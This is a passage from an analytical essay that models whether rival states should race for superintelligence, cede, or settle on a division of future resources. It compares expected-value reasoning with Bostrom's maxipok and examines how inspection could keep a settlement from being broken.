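| International consortium | 2% | 1.00 |

Racing came out at 0.754 and ceding at 0.722, though the modeller had expected ceding to score higher. The modeller then supposed that the United States gave up racing to campaign for the consortium, and that China would build the AI alone if the campaign failed. With a 10% chance of success, campaigning was worth 0.748, slightly less than racing. With a 20% chance it was worth 0.774, so the modeller concluded that 20% was enough. Campaigning and racing are worth the same when the chance of success is about one in eight.

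Readers rightly criticized the risk figures. The results imply that the United States wins the race about 53% of the time, so the average risk in a race is roughly 15%, the same as if the United States cedes and China builds the AI unopposed. One critic, who had built a similar model and found that racing was bad, thought that an unhurried China would probably be safer than a racing America. Lowering the risk under ceding from 15% to just 11% would make ceding slightly better than racing.

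The model's estimates were meant to suit a typical reader. The modeller's own were much gloomier, at about 60% overall, mostly from races, and 45% without a race. If those two figures replace the model's and everything else stays the same, racing is worth about 0.35 and ceding about 0.47.

Another reader, who favours an international project, disagreed that campaigning for one means giving up the race. If the United States keeps racing until China agrees, a failed campaign leaves it where it was, and even a small chance of success justifies a campaign that requires little sacrifice. The 20% figure applies only to a country that stops racing before it negotiates.

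The result is close partly because the modeller valued a Chinese-led future so highly. After a race, a Chinese-led future is worth 84% as much as an American-led one (0.80/0.95). If it were worth nothing, racing would be worth about 0.45 and ceding would be worth zero. A country that had stopped racing would then need a 46% chance of getting its consortium to match the value of racing.

### Adding the rival's future to the rule

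The acceptance rule needs the same kind of input. Let v, the rival-future value, be the value by one's own lights of a unit of resources the rival controls, where one's own use counts as 1. The base case sets v at zero. (The enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' race model is 1 − v.)

A party that loses a race which everyone survives now gets v rather than nothing, and under a settlement it also values the rival's share at v per unit. So racing is worth

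(1 − r)[p + (1 − p)v]

and settling is worth

(1 − c)[s + (1 − s)v].

For any v below 1, the two are equal when

s = p(1 − a) − a × v/(1 − v).

The first part is the old threshold, and the second adjusts it for the value of the rival's future. When v is positive, a catastrophe destroys something of value even if the rival was going to win, so the party should accept less to avoid one. When v is negative, the party should demand more.

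The party from earlier has a 60% chance of winning, a race risk of 20% and a settlement risk of 5%, so a is about 15.8%. The last column assumes that the rival values a future the party controls as much as the party values a future the rival controls.

| Rival-future value (v) | Value of racing | Smallest acceptable share | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 35% | 47% |
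| 0.2 | 0.54 | 47% | 24% |
| 0 | 0.48 | 50.5% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0.32 | 56% | 5% |
| −1.5 | 0 | 60% | none |
| −3 | −0.48 | 62% | none |

The threshold changes little as the rival gets worse. Even if v were minus a million, the party should settle for about 66% of the resources. At that value, the party would care only about keeping resources out of the rival's hands. Racing gives the rival a 32% chance of getting everything (a 40% chance of winning, times an 80% chance that anyone survives). A settlement that leaves the rival a third of the resources also gives it about 32% on average, because there is a 5% chance that the settlement ends in catastrophe. The prospect of a worse rival winning is therefore a strong argument against ceding but a much weaker one against settling, since the rival may also win the race.

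Mutual loathing hurts the prospects of a deal more. When both sides have the same v, the bargaining range has width a × (1 + v)/(1 − v). At v = −0.5 it is a third of its base-case width. At v = −1 it disappears, because each side counts the other's gains as equal losses of its own, so a catastrophe that harms one side benefits the other just as much. If the two sides have different values of v, a deal is possible whenever settling is safer and the product of those values is less than 1. For example, a party at −3 can settle with one at −0.2, but not with one at −0.5.

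The formula uses the same v for a race and a settlement, although a rival that has signed an agreement might behave better than one that has conquered everyone. For example, the terms could forbid torture or let people leave. Suppose v is −0.5 if the rival wins the race, but such terms raise it to zero under a settlement. The party's threshold then falls from 56% to about 34%, a bigger concession than it would make if the settlement were instead made perfectly safe. The deal Aschenbrenner has in mind would lose some of this benefit, because it guarantees China that nobody will interfere in its affairs.

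### When extinction looks better than the race

Racing has negative expected value when v is below −p/(1 − p), which is −1.5 for a party with a 60% chance of winning. Below that threshold, the usual reason for settling counts against it.

Suppose v is −3, and the rival offers this party 60% of everything, the same as its chance of winning the race. If everyone survives, the settlement is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the race has the same expected value. But the chance of survival is 95% under the settlement and 80% under the race, so settling is worth −0.57 and racing −0.48. The party rejects the offer because it values extinction at 0, which is better than −0.6, and the race makes extinction more likely.

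This party also demands more as the race gets more dangerous. If the race risk rose from 20% to 50%, the smallest share it would accept would rise from 62% to 67%, while the threshold for a party with v at zero would fall from 50.5% to about 32%. Warning this party about extinction therefore makes it harder to deal with. A larger share might help, as might terms that limit what the rival can do with its own share. Above a 75% share, even this party assigns the settlement a positive value.

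Aschenbrenner and Amodei don't seem to think anything like this. Both worry a great deal that AI could destroy humanity even if their own side is ahead, and both want time to prevent it. But if someone literally means that a rival's victory would be "worse than extinction", and their own side's odds of winning are poor, then making AI safer is no longer a reason for them to settle, and may be a reason not to.

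### When the risk depends on who finishes first

A less careful rival makes the risk of a race depend on who gets to the end of it. Suppose a party has a 70% chance of finishing first, its own AI would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time, and its rival's would do so 20% of the time. Suppose also that v is 0.5. Racing is then worth

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.75.

If the party cedes, the rival no longer has to hurry and might be somewhat safer, with a 15% risk. With a future the rival controls valued at 0.5, ceding is worth 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425, much less than the 0.75 from racing. A settlement that gives the party a share s and carries an 8% risk is worth 0.92 × [s + (1 − s) × 0.5], which exceeds 0.75 when s is above about 0.63. The party should therefore accept a settlement that gives it two thirds, but should race rather than cede or accept an even split.

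(The general formula gives the same answer, but 70% isn't the p that belongs in it. The overall race risk is 13%, and because the party's own AI is safer, its chance of having won given that everyone survived is about 72%.)

The rival may well agree to such a deal. If it also puts v at 0.5 and accepts the same risks, it should take any share above about 21%, so both sides could accept a deal that gives the leader between 63% and 79%.

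How likely a deal must be before the leader should try for one depends on what happens if the attempt fails. Suppose the leader hopes for a 70% share, which would be worth 0.782. If failure meant ceding to the rival, the leader would need to be 91% sure of success. If it could instead return to the race with its chance of finishing first only two percentage points lower, a 24% chance of success would be enough. Much of the disagreement about "stopping" is about which of these would follow a failed negotiation.

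A more reckless rival makes the settlement more attractive to the leader, provided that the rival would keep to it. If the rival's AI had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 20%, racing would be worth only 0.705, and the leader should accept 53%. Ceding to such a rival would be a terrible idea. But if China won't be careful, that is as good a reason to want it bound by an agreement as it is to refuse to cede.

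It is also unclear whether the Chinese government would be the more reckless one. A party intent on staying in power has strong reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, and it already supervises its companies closely. It also turned down advanced American chips that would have helped its labs catch up. But officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors, and a government that fears losing power could also fear losing the race. Anthropic's figures cover the labs' current behavior, which might change once the state thinks its survival is at risk.

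American and Chinese firms both become less careful in a close race, as Anthropic itself warns. Carefulness isn't a fixed national trait, so the leader's 10% might hold only when its lead is comfortable.

### How bad would a rival's victory be?

Most arguments for a low v are that the rival's future would lack something valuable, not that it would be worse than nothing. Aschenbrenner's point about correcting mistakes is one example. A permanent one-party state might give its citizens long and pleasant lives but never discover what would make the future far better, or notice that it was mistreating animals or digital minds. Moral progress seems to need people who are free to say that everyone else is wrong. If most of the possible value depends on such progress, v could be 0.1 or lower, but it would still be positive, so the party should still accept slightly less than in the base case.

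For v to be negative, the rival would have to fill its part of the universe with more bad than good, by one's own standards. Amodei describes surveillance of every conversation, personalised propaganda and drone armies that follow every citizen, which could make life very bad. He also warns that a balance of power wouldn't necessarily help, because each power could repress its own people, who would have no hope of revolt. A linear valuer who agrees should count that misery in the rival's share of a settlement too.

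People who expect better of the rival reply that governments repress because they are afraid of losing power, so a regime that nobody could overthrow might repress less. This is speculative, and entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely loosened their control voluntarily. Another reply is that differences between today's governments may stop mattering over the very long run, much as few people in Europe today could say what would be different if Carthage had beaten Rome. But that comparison assumes that the winner's institutions will eventually decay, and Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would prevent this.

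Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the grave danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asks how large the lead would have to be, in which capabilities, and how it would turn into military domination, given that factories, energy, alliances and engineers matter too. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still couldn't impose the government it wanted. If AI doesn't bring total control, whichever side finishes first, the rival or one's own, gets much less than everything.

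Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to make all those other strengths irrelevant. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish country. The more powerful AI becomes, the harder it may be to control, so people who fear the rival most because they expect AI to be overwhelmingly powerful also have more reason to think racing is risky.

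Even if the United States wins, a longtermist who wanted it to win won't decide what happens to the galaxies. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most worrying holders of such power, after the Chinese Communist Party, because AI could let a few people get around the usual safeguards, some of which are already eroding. The 2024 modeller estimated a 35% chance that American decision-makers would grab power for themselves.

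If an American victory might lead to a regime no better than the rival's, v changes, because it measures the rival's future relative to what one's own side would actually do. Suppose the chance of this is 35%, a good American future is worth 1, and either regime is worth 0.2. An American victory is then worth 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.72 on average, so v rises from 0.2 to about 0.28 and a deal becomes easier. But if either regime is worth −0.5, an American victory is worth only 0.475, and v falls from −0.5 to about −1.05. Distrust of one's own government makes a longtermist more willing to settle only if a future under such a regime would still have positive value.

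## What maxipok adds to the argument

If a rival would use the galaxies as well as one's own side would, it doesn't matter who gets them, only whether a race or a settlement is more likely to end in catastrophe. Nick Bostrom has argued that people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should let the risk of such a catastrophe dominate nearly all their decisions. His argument gives them a strong reason to settle, and it answers the obvious objection that settling causes delay. It is less persuasive for linear valuers who think the rival would waste its share.

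### Why delay costs so little

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the fact that stars are burning without anyone using their energy. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in colonising the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds can run on computers, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives per second. A utilitarian could easily conclude that nothing matters more than faster technological progress.

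Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can realistically change the date of colonisation by only years or decades. Ten million years is 1% of a billion years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The argument works for most views, utilitarian or not, on which extra good lives keep adding value and later lives count as much as earlier ones.

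At that rate, a settlement that delayed colonisation by ten years would do about as much harm as a one-in-100-million chance of catastrophe, or the loss of 200 of the 20 billion galaxies. A negotiator who gives up one percentage point of share loses a million times as much. The harm from delay is small only by comparison, since even on Bostrom's most cautious figure, ten years of delay loses about 3 × 10²¹ potential lives.

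Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls a delay of several million years "brief". An expanding civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually get. It might also do best to save most of its energy until the universe is older and colder, when some computations would use less energy. How well people use resources in the distant future therefore matters much more than when they start.

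Bostrom's 2013 paper also recommends maxipok for decisions made out of impersonal concern for humanity. He calls it "at best" a rule of thumb, useful because altruism is scarce and people shouldn't waste it. It differs from maximin, which says to choose the option with the best worst case. Nobody can eliminate every existential risk, so the worst case always includes extinction, and maximin would imply that everyone should simply enjoy the time left.

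Waiting does little harm only if the world is safe in the meantime. Suppose the world faces a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year from causes such as engineered pandemics, which advanced AI could prevent. Ten more years of waiting then add about one percentage point to the risk under a settlement, which does a million times as much harm as the delay itself. Bostrom describes a model by Binder (2021) in which people should stop waiting once another year of safety work would reduce the risk by less than the background dangers add to it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though it describes any such estimate as very speculative.

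### People alive today have less time

Delay is much worse on a person-affecting view, which gives weight mainly to people who already exist. In 2003, Bostrom thought that someone with this view should balance safety against speed, because people alive now might die before they could benefit from advanced technology. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he quantifies this tradeoff. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to build superintelligence, launching it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

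In Bostrom's model, existing people usually benefit most from waiting no more than a few years for superintelligence to become safer. Based on his life expectancies, a settlement that cut the risk from 20% to 5% would lengthen their lives on average only if it delayed superintelligence by less than about seven years. An impartial longtermist should accept more than 150 million years of delay for the same reduction.

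Governments presumably care a good deal about living people, so they may reject a slow settlement that a longtermist would welcome. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also warns that selfish actors should accept more AI risk than humanity as a whole should. But in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting stance as correct, though he thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view.

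### When the safer option is worth less

Maxipok favours any settlement that is safer than the race, however small the share on offer. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Assadi, has a formula that separates these considerations. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. An action x then improves on a baseline b by

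(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

MacAskill and Assadi call the part before the plus sign existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is trajectory impact, which comes from making the surviving future better or worse.

Suppose the party with a 60% chance of winning a race is offered half of everything by its rival, whose future it does not value. The race risk is 20% and the settlement risk is 5%. Settling instead of racing raises P from 0.80 to 0.95 and lowers K from 0.6 to 0.5.

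- The existential impact is 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09.
- The trajectory impact is 0.95 × (−0.1) = −0.095.

Settling therefore loses slightly more from the smaller share than it gains from safety. Racing is worth 0.48 and settling 0.475, so the linear valuer should race, while maxipok favours the settlement. The difference of 0.005 is equivalent to 100 million galaxies.

A strong leader can lose much more by following maxipok. If the party had a 90% chance of winning, racing would be worth 0.72, while settling for half of everything would still be worth only 0.475. Maxipok can also go wrong by favouring the race. Suppose an evenly matched party can get 60% under a settlement with a 22% risk, while the race has a 20% risk. Settling is worth 0.78 × 0.6, or about 0.47, and racing only 0.40, but maxipok favours the race because its risk is two percentage points lower.

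The two rules agree when the offered share equals the party's chance of winning. In the first example, an offer of 60% would leave K at 0.6, so the trajectory impact would be zero and only safety would matter. Maxipok is therefore a good guide to whether rivals should accept a split proportional to their odds, but not to what the split should be.

The rules also agree if the party thinks the rival would use resources just as well, so that v, the value of the rival's future, is 1. K is then 1 under any split, so the shares don't affect the choice. In the 60% example, settling for half is worth 0.95, compared with 0.80 for racing. The party should prefer half even if v is much lower, as long as it is above about 0.03. The leader with a 90% chance of winning should accept half only if v is above about 0.62.

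Maxipok is meant for people acting out of impersonal concern, who can't set v at zero just because the rival isn't on their side. They need a reason to expect the rival to produce much less of what matters. A longtermist with no such reason should follow maxipok here even if they value resources linearly.

### What counts as an OK outcome

So far, "catastrophe" has covered extinction and other disasters that deprive every party of a worthwhile future. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also includes futures in which humanity develops mature technology in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". By "dismally", he means that people could achieve only a small part of the value that was otherwise possible. He acknowledges that applying the word takes a value judgement.

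A linear valuer with v at zero therefore seems bound to count a permanent victory by the rival as an existential catastrophe, since it would produce none of the possible value. A settlement that gives the linear valuer 5% might count as one too, because 95% of the possible value would be missing and 5% is arguably "a small part". This is so even though a billion galaxies full of happy people would be a triumph by any ordinary standard.

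The table gives the chance of an OK outcome for the party with a 60% chance of winning. Each row uses a broader definition of catastrophe than the row above.

| What counts as a catastrophe | Race | Settle for half | Settle for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters for every party | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Also a rival's victory | 48% | 95% | 95% |
| Also a 5% share | 48% | 95% | 0% |
| Also any share below 90% | 48% | 0% | 0% |

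If only shared disasters count as catastrophes, maxipok favours accepting even a 5% share. If no settlement were available, it would also favour ceding everything to a rival who would be safer without competition, even though the linear valuer thinks the rival would waste it all. If a rival's victory also counts as a catastrophe, maxipok rules out ceding but favours the 5% settlement over racing even more strongly. The party should refuse 5% only if such a small share is itself a catastrophe.

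The last row fits another way Bostrom describes getting things right, though it may seem too strict because nobody would normally call 80% a small part. He describes it as putting humanity on track to use most of the resources it could reach, and to use them almost as well as possible. Someone who took that as the standard would reject half of the universe, as the linear valuer does. They would also reject 80%, which the linear valuer should accept because it is worth 0.76, compared with 0.48 for racing.

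The linear valuer's decision doesn't depend on which outcomes are labelled catastrophes. If a rival's victory counts as one, the race risk rises from 20% to 52%, and the party's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe becomes 1. The acceptance rule then gives a threshold of 1 × 0.48/0.95, or about 50.5%, the same as before. Maxipok, unlike expected value, requires a line between OK and not OK outcomes, and its verdict can depend on where someone draws that line.

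Bostrom's classification also raises a worry about dividing the universe. In one of his routes to catastrophe, humanity splinters into competing factions that can never reunite. They might fight, though he thinks they probably wouldn't fight forever, or waste cosmic resources racing to colonise space. If the waste were drastic, it would count as part of the settlement risk. If it destroyed only a tenth of each party's resources, it wouldn't count as a catastrophe, but the party should demand a share of about 56% instead of 50.5%.

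### Whether futures are all or nothing

Maxipok would rarely mislead anyone if nearly every future were either excellent or close to worthless. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) doubted that people could rely on this assumption. Values, constitutions and social norms might shape the far future without causing or preventing a catastrophe, much as typewriters left us with the QWERTY keyboard. Beckstead thought longtermists should consider every way of changing the world's long-term trajectory, of which preventing a catastrophe is only the most extreme.

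Bostrom replied by email that the concept of existential risk is more useful when likely futures divide more sharply into very good and very bad ones. He noted that extinction is all or nothing, and raised the possibility that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. Beckstead answered that anyone who isn't highly confident of this can't conclude from astronomical waste alone that reducing existential risk comes first.

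MacAskill and Assadi took up the disagreement in 2026, when longtermists' priorities already seemed to be changing. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) reports a shift over several years towards other risks from AI. She suggests that better prospects for controlling AI and worries about American government may explain the shift, but that the causes could also be sociological.

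MacAskill and Assadi use "Dichotomy" for the assumption that futures cluster around a low value and a very high one, whatever anyone does. They consider three defences of it, and each would affect a bargain between rivals differently.

Bostrom hinted at convergence as a defence. Perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve 90%. The rival would then probably use its galaxies well, so v would be close to 1 and shares would hardly matter. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. Even if very rich people ran out of selfish uses for their wealth, they might spend the rest on endless temples to a favourite god. Some selfish desires may also be limitless, such as the desire to collect galaxies.

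Futures would also cluster if there were a low ceiling on value, because a small share of resources would then be enough to achieve nearly all the possible value. But ten solar systems full of beings in agony seem about ten times as bad as one, even to people who think that making a utopia ten times larger would improve it only a little. If goodness has a ceiling but badness doesn't, the worst use of some 10²² star systems could outweigh the best possible future by a factor of 10²² or more. Even a tiny chance of that would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and someone who accepted this might promote extinction rather than follow maxipok.

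The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other use people are likely to choose. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best product "valorium". A rival who made anything else would produce almost no value by comparison, so v would be close to zero. They remain agnostic about this claim, but find some support for it in Bertrand Russell's remark that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But the perceived strength of light and sound grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly.

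### A settlement divides the future on purpose

Even if valorium exists, Dichotomy fails if different groups divide the universe. MacAskill and Assadi point out that some groups might make valorium while others don't, so the future could have any value from almost none to the maximum, depending on how much each group controls. A settlement deliberately creates this kind of division, which they treat as a possibility. If a linear valuer sees no value in the rival's future, a half share produces half of the possible value, which is about as far as a future can be from either cluster.

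Dividing territory wouldn't always make the size of each share important. If thousands of groups with unrelated values each took a small territory, good and bad uses might average out to about the same total value whatever anyone did. Preventing a catastrophe before the division could then be the most useful thing to do. But if a few AI powers bargained over enormous territories, good and bad uses wouldn't average out, and each percentage point that moved from one power to another could affect the total.

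A defender of maxipok could still argue that the shares won't last. Borders and constitutions have never survived for millions of years, and if the original split eventually stops mattering, nobody should accept extra risk for a larger share. MacAskill and Assadi reply that AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of itself and checking them for changes. The distances between stars may also make territory easier to defend than to attack. They think a permanent arrangement of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction.

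If nothing but extinction had lasting effects, that would support a rule to protect the survival of any civilisation that began with humans, which is narrower than maxipok. An AI that killed everyone and then colonised the galaxies wouldn't violate this rule, because its civilisation began with humans and would survive. So someone worried about AI takeover can't easily defend maxipok by claiming that only extinction has lasting effects.

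MacAskill and Assadi's Strong World Government case shows how maxipok can favour a harmful agreement even when nobody is bargaining over shares. In this case, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and a world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also make people less free and less diverse, permanently reducing the value of civilisation by 5%. If civilisation without the government is worth 1, preventing extinction adds 0.01 and the worse future subtracts 0.05, but maxipok still favours the government.

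An AI settlement might need a similar government to enforce it. In the 60% example, if that government made everyone's resources 5% less valuable, the party's acceptance threshold would rise from 50.5% to about 53%. An impartial longtermist with v at 1 should still accept the settlement, because it would be worth 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the race. Someone that impartial should accept a loss of value up to the share of survival chances that racing would destroy, which is about 16% here. In the Strong World Government case, going without the government destroys only 1% of survival chances, so preventing that doesn't justify a 5% loss of value.

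A settlement could also improve the future in ways that shares don't measure. MacAskill and Assadi want power spread widely enough that no country or company predominates in governing AGI, and a settlement between rivals might help. But they also recommend a temporary ban on allocating resources beyond Earth, and clauses that would require governments to renew major treaties, so a permanent division of the galaxies, agreed in a hurry to stop a race, is close to what they want to prevent.

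### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that maxipok is a rule of thumb and so can't be false. It will sometimes give wrong answers, but he thinks it should be judged by whether it does better than other rules people might realistically adopt. He accepts much of the case against MacAskill and Assadi's precise version, which says that any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at preventing catastrophe. But he isn't sure he would have endorsed that version even when he broadly believed in maxipok. He also thinks that showing better actions exist in principle isn't enough to discard the rule without practical guidance for finding them.

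By that test, maxipok does fairly well for rivals who are nearly level. With a race risk of 20% and a settlement risk of 5%, it correctly favors an even split for a linear valuer whose chance of winning is no higher than about 59%. It does badly for strong leaders, whose consent a settlement most needs. The acceptance rule is a better guide for them, though it is harder to apply.

Cotton-Barratt also thinks that a weaker form of Dichotomy would be enough to guide many decisions. Perhaps most of the permanent arrangements that would move humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Such arrangements would count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean avoiding them. He allows for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that would use it well and one that wouldn't.

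A settlement with a rival whose future has no value is that exception. If 10% is the line between a catastrophe and an OK outcome, maxipok favours refusing a 5% share and accepting a 15% share. The linear valuer with a 60% chance of winning should refuse anything up to 50.5%. Under the weaker Dichotomy, the two rules therefore agree on refusing very small offers, but they still conflict over most of the shares that rivals might seriously discuss.

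Maxipok may still be more useful for reaching agreement between rivals than for guiding one party's own decisions. The United States and China could agree that neither should do anything likely to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values should last forever, or even on how to choose them. Similarly, Bostrom suggested in his reply to Beckstead that people could converge on creating a civilisation able to resolve moral questions where it can and find mutually beneficial compromises where it can't.

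That common ground depends on which outcomes the rivals count as catastrophes. If they count only disasters that would ruin both of them, each has a reason to make the other's AI safer, even if the other wins. If each also counts the other's victory as a catastrophe, a rival that makes the other's AI safer helps bring about an outcome it wants to prevent. They could still agree on a split that both consider OK, but each would have less reason to share safety research before signing the agreement.

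## Whether a linear valuer would keep the agreement

A party signs a settlement because it prefers its share to a race. Once both sides have stopped racing, it must choose between keeping the agreement and secretly starting again while its rival stands still. Its odds of winning by restarting in secret may be much better than they were in the race.

Let d be the chance that breaking the agreement wins everything, given that no catastrophe occurs, and let q be the probability that breaking it causes an existential catastrophe. If a failed breach leaves the party with nothing, a linear valuer should keep the agreement when

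s(1 − c) ≥ d(1 − q).

Suppose a party has a half share under the settlement, which carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. If breaking it gives the party a 90% chance of winning and carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, breaking it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the party should break it. If verification cuts the chance of winning to 50%, breaking the agreement is worth only 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the party should keep it.

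At a d of 0.9, this party would keep the agreement only if it got at least an 85% share, and its rival may be in the same position. The two sides' chances of winning a race sum to 1, but their chances of winning by a surprise breach can sum to nearly 2, since each assumes that the other side is still complying. Two linear valuers can therefore sign a split that neither would keep. With the risks above, a split that both would keep exists only if their values of d sum to no more than about 1.06. For example, if d is 0.7 for the leader and 0.3 for the laggard, both would keep a deal that gave the leader two thirds, but the leader would break an even split.

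Linear valuers should want inspectors to watch them, because nobody will sign an agreement with a party they expect to cheat. If a race carries a 20% risk, it is worth 0.4 to each of two evenly matched rivals. An even split made reliable by inspections is worth 0.475 to each, which is a gain equivalent to 1.5 billion galaxies. Each should therefore be willing to give up its own chance to cheat if the other does the same.

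Some longtermists would keep the agreement because they had promised to. That would make them better partners, but a rival government can't easily check whether they feel bound by their promises, and the people who signed may not be in charge later.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

Aschenbrenner objected to a treaty because he thought cheating would be too tempting. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, posted in August 2026, replies that holding back can be each side's best choice if the risk of catastrophe is high enough.

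In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a stag hunt, each player does better by making the same choice as the other. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects to be left alone should go after a rabbit. To cooperate, each hunter needs good evidence that the other will turn up, but neither needs to threaten the other with punishment.

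The essay assigns a value of 0 to the outcome where neither side builds superintelligence. Winning with an AI that stays under control is worth W, and doom is worth D, a negative number. If the chance of doom is x, building while the rival holds back is worth

(1 − x)W − x|D|.

This is positive when x is below W/(W + |D|), and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Above that critical risk, a side that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, so the game is a stag hunt. If the rival is building, the best reply is to build as well, at any risk short of certain doom. (In a comment below the essay, its author adds that this may change if the loser's AI can also cause doom, because each side might then do better to pause even if the other doesn't.)

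The critical risk is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. The essay describes nine as a conservative figure, so it concludes that an agreement is feasible given what many people who run AI companies believe.

A linear valuer with a secure half share would gain half of everything by winning and lose half through doom, so W and |D| are equal and the critical risk is 50%. More generally, for a share s, W is 1 − s and |D| is s, so the critical risk is 1 − s. A 10% risk therefore deters a linear valuer only if it already has at least a 90% share, and two rivals can't both have that.

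The essay argues against Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless one's probability of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash's figure is close to right for a linear valuer, though most people would be deterred at a lower probability. If settling carries a 5% risk, a linear valuer certain to win by cheating would keep a half share only if cheating carried a risk of at least 52.5%. A reader of the essay also pointed out that a winner could use everything within reach for its own values, which might outweigh the badness of doom. The reader thought this hardly mattered, because real decision-makers don't reason like utilitarians.

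Linear valuers who think well of the rival are easier to hold to a deal. If v is the value of a future the rival controls, the critical risk becomes (1 − s)(1 − v). When s is 0.5 and v is 0.8, the critical risk is 10%, the same as for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If v is −0.5 instead, it rises to 75%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also describe the race as a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it could start a war, end in loss of control, or destroy democracy in the country that won. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is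 more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back, so verification can be far from perfect.

That conclusion depends on what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states race out of fear for their own survival, so a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. A linear valuer with half the universe also wants the other half, and would be tempted to cheat even if it trusted its rival completely.

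### How much inspection a linear valuer needs

Gan models two governments that have agreed to pause, either of which can secretly advance. If inspectors discover the breach in time, the other government restarts and the two are back in an even race. Otherwise, the government that cheated gains full control. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter either government, even though a breach would still succeed about two times in three.

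The governments in Gan's model also have reason to comply because they value survival even without control over the future, and because a pause saves them the cost of development. A linear valuer in the base case gives no weight to mere survival, and development costs are trivial next to the prize. Gan assumes a 10% risk of catastrophe if both sides pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Complying is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the linear valuer, an undetected breach 0.8, and an even race 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If a detected breach leads to an even race, deterring the linear valuer takes a 70% chance of detection.

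A linear valuer also needs to trust its rival more than the states described by Katzke and Futerman do. If inspectors would catch 80% of breaches, it should comply only if it thinks the rival is at least 55% likely to comply. If they would catch 90%, that threshold falls to 23%.

Linear valuers do have one advantage as enforcers, because their threat to restart is easier to believe. In one version of Gan's model, a race is so dangerous at first that a leader who caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race. The leader therefore can't deter the rival until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. A linear valuer who sees no value in the rival's future would gain nothing by waiting, so it should always restart. With the risks in the previous example, a linear valuer should still restart as long as v is below 0.6.

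Breaches get harder to catch in time the longer a pause lasts, because the time Gan's follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six over two years. If inspectors have the same chance of finding a breach each month, and would catch 70% of breaches at the start of the pause, they would catch only 44% after two years.

In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring eventually exceeds the benefit governments get from cooperating. This happens after 18.9 months in the main example. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but couldn't start if it cost twice as much. A linear valuer gains 15% of all future resources, or three billion galaxies, by cooperating instead of racing, so no inspection budget on Earth would be too large. For a linear valuer, the agreement depends on whether inspectors can work fast enough at any price.

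Evenly matched rivals should find an even split acceptable, but they may find it especially hard to enforce. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Enforcement is harder still between two countries with equal capabilities, because a country that cheats is ahead as soon as it starts.

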